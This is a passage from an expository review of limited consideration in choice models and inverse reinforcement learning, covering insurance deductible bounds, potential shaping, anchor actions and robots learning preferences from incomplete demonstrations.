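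If the groceries were better than both other orders, they would take the same fraction of choices from each, and the ratio would stay the same. If they were worse than both, they would take none, and the ratio would again stay the same. The ratio can therefore change only if the groceries rank between the two. In that case, the order that loses choices is the worse one, so the ranking from best to worst must be pizza, groceries, curry. Since the curry lost half its choices relative to the pizza, the courier notices the groceries half the time.

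The other probabilities follow from choices between pairs. The courier takes the groceries twice as often as the pizza when those are the two options. If $g$ is the probability of noticing the pizza, then $0.5(1-g)/g = 2$, so $g$ is 0.2. The same method gives 0.9 for the curry.

The analyst therefore needs at least three options and several different menus, but does not need to know how often nothing was chosen. Horan warns that this is unusual and that non-choice matters more in other models.

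The model's default is also a strange outside option because the person takes it only when they notice nothing else. If a courier carefully reads a $9 order and decides to go home, the model treats them as if they hadn't seen it. The model assumes that every order is better than going home, so it cannot estimate a reservation value. It ranks the orders but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. It also assumes that noticing one order doesn't affect the chance of noticing another, which is doubtful if the two are side by side on a screen.

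### Knowing only how many options people compared

Both approaches need choices from many different menus, but most car insurance buyers choose from only one. Other methods use panel data or asymmetries in how demand responds to changes in different products. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams, 2017) uses these asymmetries. Barseghyan and colleagues instead assume only that everyone compares at least $\kappa$ options, where $\kappa$ is 2 or more. They don't restrict which options people compare or how the choice set depends on preferences.

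If someone compares at least $\kappa$ options and picks the best, at least $\kappa - 1$ options are worse than the one they picked. When the feasible set has $n$ options, the choice is therefore among the person's $n - \kappa + 1$ best. For example, people who compare at least two of three options choose their favourite or second favourite.

Suppose half the population chooses option $a$. Anyone who ranks $a$ last must be in the other half, so

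$$P(a \text{ ranked last}) \le 1 - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The data imply nothing more about where people rank $a$. Everyone might rank it first, if half of them did not consider it. It might also be everyone's second choice, if half of them did not consider their favourite. If everyone had compared all three options, exactly half would rank $a$ first.

| Option | Share choosing it | Share ranking it first, if all compare three | Share ranking it first, if all compare at least two | Share ranking it last, either way |
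|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 50% |
| $b$ | 30% | 30% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 70% |
| $c$ | 20% | 20% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 80% |

The limits in the last column are the same under both assumptions. Weakening the assumption removes all the information about which options people like most but leaves the information about which they like least unchanged.

For larger feasible sets, the analyst has to check groups of options as well as single ones. The general condition is

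$$P(\text{choice in } K) \le P(K \text{ contains at least one of the person's } n-\kappa+1 \text{ best options})$$

for every group $K$ with fewer than $\kappa$ members. Larger groups always satisfy it, because only $\kappa - 1$ options are outside a person's best $n - \kappa + 1$.

Checking options in groups can rule out proposals that pass when each option is checked alone. Suppose there are four options and everyone chooses from at least three of them, so each person chooses one of their two best. An analyst proposes that half the population likes $a$ and $b$ best and the other half likes $c$ and $d$ best. If 40% choose $a$ and 40% choose $b$, each share satisfies the condition, since half the population could have chosen either one. But together the shares make 80%, and only half the population could have chosen $a$ or $b$, so the proposal is wrong. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that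 the bounds from all these inequalities together are sharp.

The analyst can still derive bounds when a few people have only one option, but needs an upper limit on their number. If up to 20% of the population had no real choice, the share ranking $a$ last could be as high as 62.5%. If up to half had no real choice, the 50% share choosing $a$ would imply nothing about how people rank it.

### Car insurance deductibles

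Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to 111,890 American households that first bought car insurance from one large company between 1998 and 2007. For collision cover, each household chose a deductible, the amount it would pay after an accident before the insurer covered the rest. The options were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000, and lower deductibles cost more. The researchers knew the price of every deductible for each household and estimated each household's probability of making a claim, which averaged 8.8% a year.

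About 65% of households chose the $500 deductible. Lowering it to $250 cost an average of $65 more a year. With an 8.8% chance of a claim, the extra $250 of cover pays out only $22 a year on average, so a household that chose the $250 deductible looks very averse to risk. But if the sales agent never quoted the $500 deductible, or the household ruled it out because it couldn't find $500 in an emergency, the choice is much weaker evidence of risk aversion.

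The researchers assumed that every household compared at least three deductibles, so it must have chosen one of its three best. They also assumed that households maximise expected utility, and that risk aversion differs between households but does not change with wealth. The same distribution of risk aversion has to satisfy the inequalities at every combination of price and claim risk, which is how the researchers infer amounts of money from rankings.

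They express average risk aversion as a risk premium, which is the amount beyond the expected loss of $100 that a household with that risk aversion would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The table compares their 95% confidence interval with the results of two models that specify how choice sets form.

| Assumption about choice sets | Risk premium at average risk aversion |
|---|---|
| At least three deductibles, and nothing else | $62 to $307 |
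| Random, with all sets of the same size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| Random, with each deductible having its own chance of inclusion | $211 to $216 |

The last model is a version of Manzini and Mariotti's. Its interval is $5 wide, compared with $245 when the researchers assume only a minimum size for the choice set. The extra precision comes from the assumption about how choice sets form. The middle model has the narrowest interval, but it is inconsistent with the data.

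Barseghyan and colleagues emphasise the lower limits. A mean risk premium of $62 is modest, and the data are compatible with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk. Earlier studies that assumed full choice sets often found risk aversion that seems implausibly high. One, using Israeli data, implied a premium of $267, but that figure is also inside the new interval. The study shows that low risk aversion can explain the choices, but it does not establish that households have low risk aversion.

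The results also depend on how large the random shocks are, where these are shocks like those in the softmax rule. Shocks with a standard deviation of 10% of the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles hardly change the interval. At 50%, the data can no longer rule out that every household is indifferent to risk.

### How many households needed limited choice sets

The study also estimates that at least 76% of households did not compare all five deductibles. Part of the evidence is that 15.2% of households chose the $200 deductible, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Almost no household should have chosen it, because the company charged the same amount to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as from $200 to $100. Anyone willing to pay for the first $50 reduction should have been willing to pay the same again for a further $100. Barseghyan and colleagues show that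 standard models with full choice sets, including softmax, cannot produce this pattern of choices.

Other evidence comes from comparing groups of households. Groups that face higher prices and have lower claim risk should choose higher deductibles, but in 3% of comparisons they did not. A stricter test that uses the study's model of risk aversion found contradictions in 15%.

Only 16.7% of households chose a deductible that, under the model, could not have been their best at any permitted level of risk aversion. The 76% figure depends on the further assumption that the number of deductibles a household compares is unrelated to its risk aversion. Suppose one deductible is the best for 40% of households but only 10% choose it. Without the assumption, at least 30% of households must have missed their best option, so up to 70% could have compared every deductible. With the assumption, the share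 that compared every deductible must be the same among the 40% as among everyone else. At most a quarter of the 40% chose their best option, so at most a quarter of all households can have compared every deductible.

The finding also depends on the model of risk. Some customers may have looked at all five options and chosen $200 because it felt like a sensible middle choice, or because they misjudged the prices. The study would count them as having limited choice sets.

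### Whether the minimum size can be justified

Barseghyan and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that every household compared at least three deductibles. The assumption is close to the usual one that people compare every option, and three is the highest minimum the data allow. Neither reason is evidence that every household did compare at least three. A minimum of two fits the data equally well, and using it could widen the range of possible preferences but not narrow it.

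Some households may have compared fewer deductibles than the researchers assumed. A customer who accepts the one deductible an agent suggests has a choice set of one, as does a customer who renews a policy without looking at it. The researchers avoided the renewal problem by using only each household's first purchase, but they had no record of what the agents quoted. A rule requiring agents to quote three prices would support the assumption much better.

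The minimum number of options that people are assumed to compare also has to be large relative to the total. If people compare at least two of 100 options, a choice shows only that the chosen option was not their least favourite. In simulations with 101 deductibles, Barseghyan and colleagues found that raising the minimum from 10 to 90 greatly narrowed the results.

Researchers who want a single answer have to assume more about how choice sets form. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, study households that choose deductibles for two kinds of car insurance at once. They allow for two types of household that evaluate risk differently, and they point identify the distribution of risk preferences within each type. To do so, they assume that, among households of the same type, the options a household considers are unrelated to its risk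 aversion. This assumption would fail if, for example, cautious households never looked at high deductibles, a possibility that the 2021 bounds allow.

Even a well-founded minimum covers only the options on the analyst's list. Some households presumably also got quotes from other insurers, and those that preferred a rival's policy are missing from the company's records. The bounds therefore describe the risk aversion of the company's customers, which may differ from that of all the households that asked for a price.

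## What complete demonstrations reveal about a reward function

The insurance researchers did not know which deductibles each household had compared. Suppose instead that a courier always compares every available action, and that an analyst knows every state the courier was in, every action available there and the exact probability that the courier chose each one. The analyst also knows the discount factor and how likely each action is to lead to each later state. Many different reward functions still fit the courier's behaviour equally well.

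Even in this favourable case, the courier's beliefs about where actions lead must match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust consider this a strong assumption. They also describe a study of professional tennis in which researchers treated the reward as known, because servers want to win the game. The researchers then used the direction of serves to infer what servers believed about their chances.

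### Differences within a state

Suppose a courier who is downtown in the evening has to choose between taking a last job and going home, and takes the job 80% of the time. If $\sigma$ is 1, the softmax choice rule implies that the job is worth $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, more than going home. If going home is worth 0, the job is worth 1.39. If going home is worth −3, perhaps because the journey is long, the job is worth −1.61, but the courier behaves the same way as when going home is worth 0.

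The analyst of tuna sales had no count of the people who bought nothing. Here the analyst has the equivalent figure, 20%, but the data still do not determine the level of the values. The data also cannot separate the size of the rewards from $\sigma$. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) therefore set $\sigma$ to 1 and measure rewards in units of $\sigma$.

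Earlier in the day, the courier also has to think about where each job leads. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ for the average value of being in state $s$, including the shocks:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,E[V(s') \mid s,a], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The probability of taking action $a$ is $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$. Dividing one action's probability by another's removes $V(s)$:

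$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

Action probabilities determine the differences in long-run value between actions in the same state, but not the values themselves, so they cannot show whether one state is better than another.

Economists and computer scientists reached this model by different routes. In Rawat and Rust's account, Rust's 1987 work on replacing bus engines extended McFadden's model to decisions over time. In 1993, Hotz and Miller used the equation above to estimate rewards without solving the chooser's whole planning problem again for every candidate reward function. In their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator always takes a best action. A reward of zero everywhere then fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. They looked for the reward function under which the demonstrated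 behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues adopted softmax behaviour instead. They looked for the most random policy that matched the demonstrations on certain features, which is equivalent to giving the demonstrator a bonus for unpredictability. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that each sequence of states and actions has the same probability under this bonus as under the economists' private shocks.

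### Potential shaping

Suppose the courier's day starts with a choice between job A, which ends downtown, and job B, which ends in the suburbs. The courier then either takes one last job or goes home, and the day ends. The courier chooses A and B equally often, and takes the last job 80% of the time downtown and 50% in the suburbs. There is no discounting within the day, so $\beta$ is 1. All three reward functions in this table produce exactly that behaviour.

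| Reward for | Going home is worth 0 everywhere | Going home from downtown is worth −3 | Logarithm of each probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | −0.92 | 2.08 | −0.69 |
| Job B | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Last job, downtown | 1.39 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Going home from downtown | 0 | −3 | −1.61 |
| Last job, suburbs | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Going home from the suburbs | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |

If going home is worth 0 everywhere, being downtown is worth 1.61 and being in the suburbs is worth 0.69. The courier is indifferent between A and B on average, so job A itself must be worth 0.92 less than job B. If going home from downtown is instead worth −3, everything the courier can do downtown is worth 3 less, but job A is worth 3 more. The courier gains 3 by taking job A and loses 3 once downtown, so there is no reason to choose differently.

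The general version of this change is *potential shaping*. Pick any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward function with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,E[\Phi(s') \mid s,a].$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is −3 downtown and 0 everywhere else.

To see why behaviour stays the same, suppose that every long-run value in state $s$ rises by $\Phi(s)$. Then $V(s)$ also rises by $\Phi(s)$, because adding the same number to every $Q$ in the formula for $V$ adds that number to the result. The new long-run value of an action is

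$$\tilde r(s,a) + \beta\,E[V(s') + \Phi(s') \mid s,a] = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s),$$

which confirms the supposition. All the actions in a state gain the same amount, so their probabilities do not change.

Ng and colleagues described potential shaping in 1999 as a way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving the converse for softmax behaviour. If two reward functions give the same action probabilities under the same transitions and discount factor, one must be a shaped version of the other. The number of unknowns fits this result. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ unknown rewards but only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The $|S|$ unknowns left undetermined are the values of the potential, one for each state.

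The reward function in the last column of the table is $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. It gives every state a value of exactly 0, so the courier seems to choose whatever is best at the time, without considering what comes next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that such a reward function exists for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the courier plans ahead, or even that the model is right.

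### The anchor action

To pick one reward function from the family, economists usually assume they know the reward for one action in each state, the *anchor action*. This is often an outside option with its reward set to zero. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a model by Lee and co-authors of people who read serialised fiction. After each episode, readers can continue or stop, and stopping has a reward of zero and ends the problem.

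Magnac and Thesmar showed that anchor actions are enough to identify every other reward. The proof, which Kang sets out in full, begins with two expressions for the long-run value of the anchor action. Call this action $a_s$ and its known reward $g(s)$. The softmax choice rule gives

$$Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + \ln \pi(a_s \mid s),$$

and the definition of $Q$ gives

$$Q(s,a_s) = g(s) + \beta\,E[V(s') \mid s,a_s].$$

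Setting them equal leaves an equation in which only $V$ is unknown:

$$V(s) = g(s) - \ln \pi(a_s \mid s) + \beta\,E[V(s') \mid s,a_s].$$

There is one such equation for each state. They have exactly one solution if $\beta$ is below 1, or if the problem always ends, as the courier's day does. The solution is the discounted total of $g(s) - \ln \pi(a_s \mid s)$ that someone would collect by taking the anchor action every time. Once the analyst has $V$, the other rewards follow from

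$$r(s,a) = V(s) + \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \beta\,E[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

The courier downtown goes home with probability 0.2. If the reward for going home is set to 0, $V$ is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61, and the reward for the last job is $1.61 + \ln 0.8$, or 1.39. Setting the reward for going home to −3 instead lowers both figures by 3.

The calculation needs a good estimate of the anchor action's probability, which is hard to get if people rarely take that action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the method by fixing an average of the rewards in each state. In medicine, for instance, an analyst could set this average using the recorded outcomes of standard care.

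Some computer scientists restrict the form of the reward function instead. Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from imitations, then uses its score to try to separate a reward from a potential. Kang shows that this split recovers the reward, up to a constant, only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action has only one possible outcome, the possible moves connect the states well enough, and training reaches its exact optimum. The first condition would be hard to accept for couriers, since it means they can prefer one job to another only because of where it leads.

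### Whether the anchor is harmless

Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because any pattern of behaviour is compatible with any anchor. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous" and warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions, even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) also lists bias from normalising payoffs as a problem for models of forward-looking agents in general.

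Kang is right that the anchor does not restrict behaviour, but it does restrict how states compare. In a single decision, setting the outside option to zero only fixes the starting point of the scale. Setting it to zero in every state also assumes that it is equally good everywhere. If going home is always worth 0, the courier is better off downtown than in the suburbs by 0.92. If it is worth −3 from downtown, the courier is worse off there by 2.08. Using a constant other than zero would not avoid this assumption, and adding the same amount to every reward in every state would not affect any choice in a problem that never ends, even under new transitions.

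An anchor is easier to defend when its payoff is on record. Kang's example is Rust's model of bus engines, where replacing the engine is the anchor and its cost is supposedly part of the specification. But van der Laan and colleagues give the same replacement cost as a typical parameter that researchers estimate. A cost that has to be estimated cannot also serve as the known payoff.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, accept an arbitrary anchor when the goal is only to find some reward function that reproduces the behaviour. When the goal is to predict what people would do in new circumstances, they want the true reward function. They overstate the problem when they say that counterfactual analysis is impossible if the analyst knows the rewards only up to potential shaping.

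### Which predictions survive

The three reward functions for the courier agree about some changes and disagree about others.

| Probability of choosing job A | Going home is worth 0 everywhere | Going home from downtown is worth −3 | Logarithm of each probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| If there are no last jobs downtown | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| If job A ends in the suburbs | 29% | 89% | 50% |

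When the last jobs downtown disappear, job A still leads downtown, so the advance and the repayment still cancel. When job A ends in the suburbs instead, the courier keeps the advance of 3 without repaying it, and the prediction depends on an anchor that cannot be checked against the data. The percentages in the bottom row also apply to a courier who stops caring about what happens after the first job, because the advance and the repayment no longer cancel when the discount factor changes. Observing the courier after such a change could rule out some of the reward functions.

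Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward function in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Potential shaping raises the value of every policy by the average potential of the starting state, which cancels in the difference between two policies' values. For example, taking job A and then going home is worth 0.92 less than taking job B and then going home under all three reward functions. An analyst who only wants to compare policies can therefore use the logarithms of the probabilities as rewards without an anchor.

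The same paper shows that removing actions has predictable effects on both behaviour and value. The effect of adding a known bonus is also predictable. If the platform adds a bonus worth 1 to every last job downtown, the new reward functions still differ only by potential shaping, so they predict the same response. The response to a 10% increase in the reward for those jobs cannot be predicted, because the increase would make them more attractive if their reward is 1.39 and less attractive if it is −1.61.

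Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a general test for these cases. A quantity is independent of the normalisation only if it is the same for every set of unknowns that is equivalent under the model. Levels of welfare and percentage changes usually fail this test. Losing the last jobs downtown lowers the value of being there by 1.61 under every reward function in the table. If going home is worth 0, this is a loss of 100%. If going home from downtown is worth −3, the value of being downtown was already negative, so a percentage makes no sense. Gao compares this to warming from 1°C to 11°C, an increase of 1,000% in Celsius but only 3.6% in kelvins.

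Changes in welfare measured in money can pass the test. In the standard one-off logit model with prices, the anchor cancels when the analyst subtracts one welfare level from another, and the analyst can then use the effect of price to convert the difference into dollars. Gao, citing Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, notes an exception when people's choices affect one another. A policy can then change the value of the outside option, so setting that value to zero both before and after the policy can make the measured welfare change wrong.

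### Matching the data to the purpose

Data that leave the reward function ambiguous may still be sufficient for a particular purpose. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient for a purpose, such as finding the best policy, if every reward function in a group leads to the same result.

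In their setting, rewards can also depend on the next state, which adds to the ambiguity. Suppose a job is equally likely to end downtown or in the suburbs. A reward of $x$ for ending downtown and $2-x$ for ending in the suburbs averages 1 whatever $x$ is, so behaviour cannot reveal $x$. If the job later always ends downtown, its reward is $x$, which could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for every action whose transition probabilities change. This result does not apply if rewards depend only on the current state and action, but the courier's choice between A and B shows that potential shaping can still make predictions wrong.

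They find that most kinds of data are enough to compute the best policy in the same environment. This includes demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally, even though these leave more of the reward function undetermined than almost any other source. Comparisons that only rank outcomes are an exception. When actions have uncertain results, the best policy can depend on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking does not show.

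Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can reveal more than demonstrations do. Over a sequence of $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$, potential shaping adds

$$\Phi(s_0) - \beta^n\,\Phi(s_n)$$

to the total discounted reward. In a sequence that never ends, the last term vanishes, so two such sequences from the same starting state gain the same amount, and comparing them reveals nothing about the potential. Shorter pieces can end in different states. If the courier compared job A with job B on the understanding that nothing would follow either, the three reward functions would predict different answers.

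Skalse and colleagues prove that softmax comparisons between all possible trajectory fragments, including single steps and empty sequences, determine the reward for every possible transition. The randomness helps because the frequency of each answer shows how much the two options differ in total reward. But this requires unlimited repetitions of each comparison and an exactly correct model of people's mistakes.

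*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity that remains when the model of behaviour is correct from errors that arise when it is wrong. If an analyst assumes the log is complete when an action is missing from it, the model is wrong and the inferred rewards may be too. An analyst who allows for missing actions avoids that mistake but has to accept a wider range of answers. A fuller log would help in both cases, but no log of the same courier's actions under the same conditions can show whether going home from downtown is worth 0 or −3.

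## Demonstrations that leave out alternatives

The analyst who studied the courier's choices between jobs and going home knew every action the courier had compared. Most demonstrations don't come with a list of alternatives. A recording shows the route a driver took or the treatment a doctor gave, and the analyst has to guess what else the driver or doctor considered. The softmax choice rule treats a whole demonstration as one alternative, whose value is its total reward. The demonstration the person gave is in the numerator, but the alternatives they passed up appear only in the denominator, and the recording doesn't show which ones belong there.

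### The shopper who missed the cheap peanuts

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. One is cheap and has extra peanuts but dull packaging, and the other is expensive and flashy. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packs, it concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

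The error can be large enough to reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the shopper values the cheap pack 1 unit above the flashy one, with $\sigma$ set to 1. They always see the flashy pack but notice the cheap one only half the time. When they see both, they buy the cheap pack 73% of the time, so overall they buy it 37% of the time and the flashy pack 63% of the time. A robot that assumes the shopper always saw both infers a difference of $\ln(0.366/0.634)$, or −0.55, instead of the true value of 1.

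If $q$ is the chance of noticing the cheap pack, $P$ the share of trips on which the shopper buys it and $d$ its extra value, then

$$P = q\,\frac{e^d}{1+e^d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \ln\frac{P}{q-P}.$$

The purchases reveal $P$ but not $q$. If $q$ lies between 0.4 and 1, the difference lies between −0.55 and 2.36, and it is positive when $q$ is below 0.73. Observing more purchases would not narrow this range.

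The robot's estimate of −0.55 is the lowest value in the range. The range has no highest value without an assumption about $q$, because the difference grows without limit as $q$ falls towards 37%. The lower limit also depends on the shopper always seeing the flashy pack. If they sometimes missed it too, the difference could be far below −0.55.

The same thing happens when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as price and packaging. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains that fitting the softmax model means adjusting the weights until the average features of the recorded choices match the averages the model predicts over all the alternatives in the analyst's denominator. If a robot's model treats the cheap pack as always in view, the fit can account for the pack's low sales only by lowering the weight on cheapness. The review warns more generally that leaving out part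 of a person's situation can make the learned reward absorb their beliefs and constraints.

A robot may have to act without knowing $q$. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data, then act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit. If $q$ is between 0.4 and 1, buying the cheap pack for the shopper loses at most 0.55, while buying the flashy one could lose 2.36, so the robot should buy the cheap pack. But this decision depends on what the robot can assume about attention. If it knew that $q$ was at least 0.6, buying the flashy pack would lose at most 0.44, and the robot should buy that one instead.

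### Five ways to guess wrong

Freedman and colleagues tested how harmful different kinds of wrong choice set are. They used four simulated 20-by-20 grids, each with a start in one corner, a goal in the opposite corner and patches of lava. The reward combined a known bonus for reaching the goal with unknown weights on lava and on each step. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in their choice set, and a robot used it to update its beliefs about the weights.

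The robot did this once with the correct choice set and once with a wrong one. *Regret* is the true reward that the robot lost by planning with the beliefs from the wrong set instead of those from the correct one. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes moves the robot's beliefs closer to the truth by chance.

The researchers sorted the errors by two features. The first was whether the robot's list of possible demonstrations left out some that the person could give, included some that the person could not give, or did both. The second was whether the best demonstration, among the person's real options and those on the robot's list, was one the person could give or one that appeared only on the robot's list. They tested 24 random pairs of choice sets for each kind of error.

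| The robot's list | Could the person give the best demonstration? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The mean was 2.06 because regret was very high in a few cases. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 pairs. With so few cases, the mean is a rough estimate, but there is a clear reason for the very high regrets.

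Suppose a person dislikes lava but can take only two routes, one crossing three squares of lava and the other crossing four. They choose the route with three. The robot is deciding whether each square of lava is worth −1 or +1 to the person.

| Lava squares on the routes the robot lists | Chance of this choice if lava is worth −1 | Chance if lava is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (correct) | 73% | 27% |
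| 0, 1, 3 and 4 | 3.5% | 26% |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 3.5% | 84% |

With the correct list, the choice favours the hypothesis that the person dislikes lava. If the robot adds two routes that the person could not take, the choice favours the opposite hypothesis, that they love lava, by 7 to 1. The person passed up the route with four squares of lava, which still counts against their loving lava. If the robot also omits that route, the chosen route has the most lava on the list, and the odds rise to 24 to 1.

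A complete reversal of this kind requires the person's choice to be the worst item on the robot's list. This can happen only when the list includes a better demonstration that the person could not give and omits the ones they turned down. If the person could have given the best demonstration, they would have. If the list contained every option the person had, plus some that were impossible, it would include something worse that they rejected, provided they had a real choice.

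### When the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is zero if the person gives the same demonstration with either of the two choice sets and each set is as likely to be the person's as the robot's. For example, if the robot loses 3 by assuming set $Y$ when the truth is $X$, it gains 3 by assuming $X$ when the truth is $Y$. These average to zero, as in the first two rows of the table of regrets.

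This does not make any particular error harmless, because a designer who always makes the same mistake will not benefit from the opposite one. The shopper also violates the first condition, since they would usually buy the cheap peanuts if they saw them.

The experiments drew choice sets at random from all the demonstrations that would be best under some reward function. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because what people overlook isn't random. On a fifth board, they simulated a person who takes the word "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, and so never considers a route that avoids the lava altogether but stops elsewhere. The robot mistakenly assumed that the person had considered this route and rejected it, which led to a regret of 0.67.

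Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of a long list, which makes complete reversals less likely. But the robot in the peanut shop had too long a list and still got the sign wrong. A long list can also hide the problem. If a person gives a demonstration that is not on the robot's list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. With a longer list, this happens less often.

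Their table arguably supports a different strategy, in which the robot lists only demonstrations that the person certainly considered. The best demonstration on either list is then always available to the person, which rules out the two worst rows. With softmax choices, the odds between the listed alternatives also stay correct if the robot ignores choices outside the list. But the robot learns nothing about the alternatives it leaves out.

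### Forbidden or disliked

Sometimes the analyst can list every action but does not know which ones were possible. Suppose a bicycle courier makes 100 trips and never uses a certain bridge. If the bridge was open, the courier probably uses it less than 3% of the time, which would make it worth at least 3.5 units less than the alternative route. If it was closed to bicycles, it could still be the courier's favourite route.

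Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer such prohibitions from behaviour. A prohibition removes routes from the softmax denominator, which raises the predicted probability of every route that remains. Their method takes the reward function as given and searches for the prohibition that removes the most predicted probability without ruling out anything the person did.

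Suppose the known reward function predicts that the courier will use the bridge on 60% of trips, but ten recorded trips all go another way. Removing the bridge makes each recorded trip 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together about 9,500 times as likely. Removing a footpath with a predicted share of 1% would make the ten trips together only 1.1 times as likely, so the method would probably not list the footpath as forbidden even if it was. In Scobee and Sastry's test on a simulated grid, the method missed a forbidden diagonal move for this reason. The move led away from the goal, so it would rarely have been used even if it had been allowed.

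If the method could forbid any combination of actions, it would always forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one simple prohibition at a time and stop when another one would improve the fit too little. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle from their paths, but it also marked three clear squares as blocked.

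For that test, the researchers had learned the reward function from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. They could then attribute the change in behaviour to the obstacle, assuming it did not change what people wanted. The obstacle plays much the same role as the excluded variable in Heckman's correction, which affects whether a woman works but not the wage she is offered.

Without such a baseline, a strong enough dislike of the bridge would explain the courier's ten trips as well as a closed bridge does. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that researchers usually deal with this by assuming they know the rewards. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that researchers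 look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. Neither the assumed rewards nor the preference for fewer constraints comes from the demonstrations. Whether the courier dislikes the bridge or cannot use it matters when conditions change, because a $10 bonus might persuade a courier to use a bridge they dislike but would not open a closed one.

### Steps hidden from view

A recording can also omit part of what the person did. Robotics researchers call this *occlusion*. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes work by Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi on a robot that must slip past patrolling robots. It infers their reward functions by watching them, but they are out of sight for part of each round. In 2014 Bogert and Doshi left out the hidden steps and matched features only over the visible states. In 2016 Bogert and other colleagues instead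 treated the hidden steps as unknowns to estimate.

*A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) describes a method in which the learner starts with a provisional reward function and considers every way of completing the hidden part of a route. If the patrol could have gone through the kitchen or the hall, and the reward function makes the kitchen 70% likely, the learner counts 0.7 of a visit to the kitchen and 0.3 to the hall. It then re-estimates the reward function from these counts and repeats the two steps until the estimate converges.

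*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) sums over the possible completions within a single estimation problem and also allows for errors in what the learner sees. Its method was faster and more accurate than the repeated procedure at learning to sort onions by watching an expert. The hidden part can also be one aspect of an action. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a fruit picker who grips ripe and unripe fruit with different force, while a robot sees only the movement.

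Hidden steps are easier to deal with than missing alternatives. When a patrol is out of view, the places where it disappeared and reappeared limit where it could have gone. The gap in the recording also shows which steps are missing, whereas an alternative that someone considered and rejected leaves no gap. Methods for filling in hidden steps need a list of possible moves, so they still face the problem of unknown choice sets.

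### Where the untaken actions lead

An analyst may know that an action was available without knowing where it would have led. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this case with a demonstrator who always takes a best action. The analyst has a set of recordings and can't ask for more.

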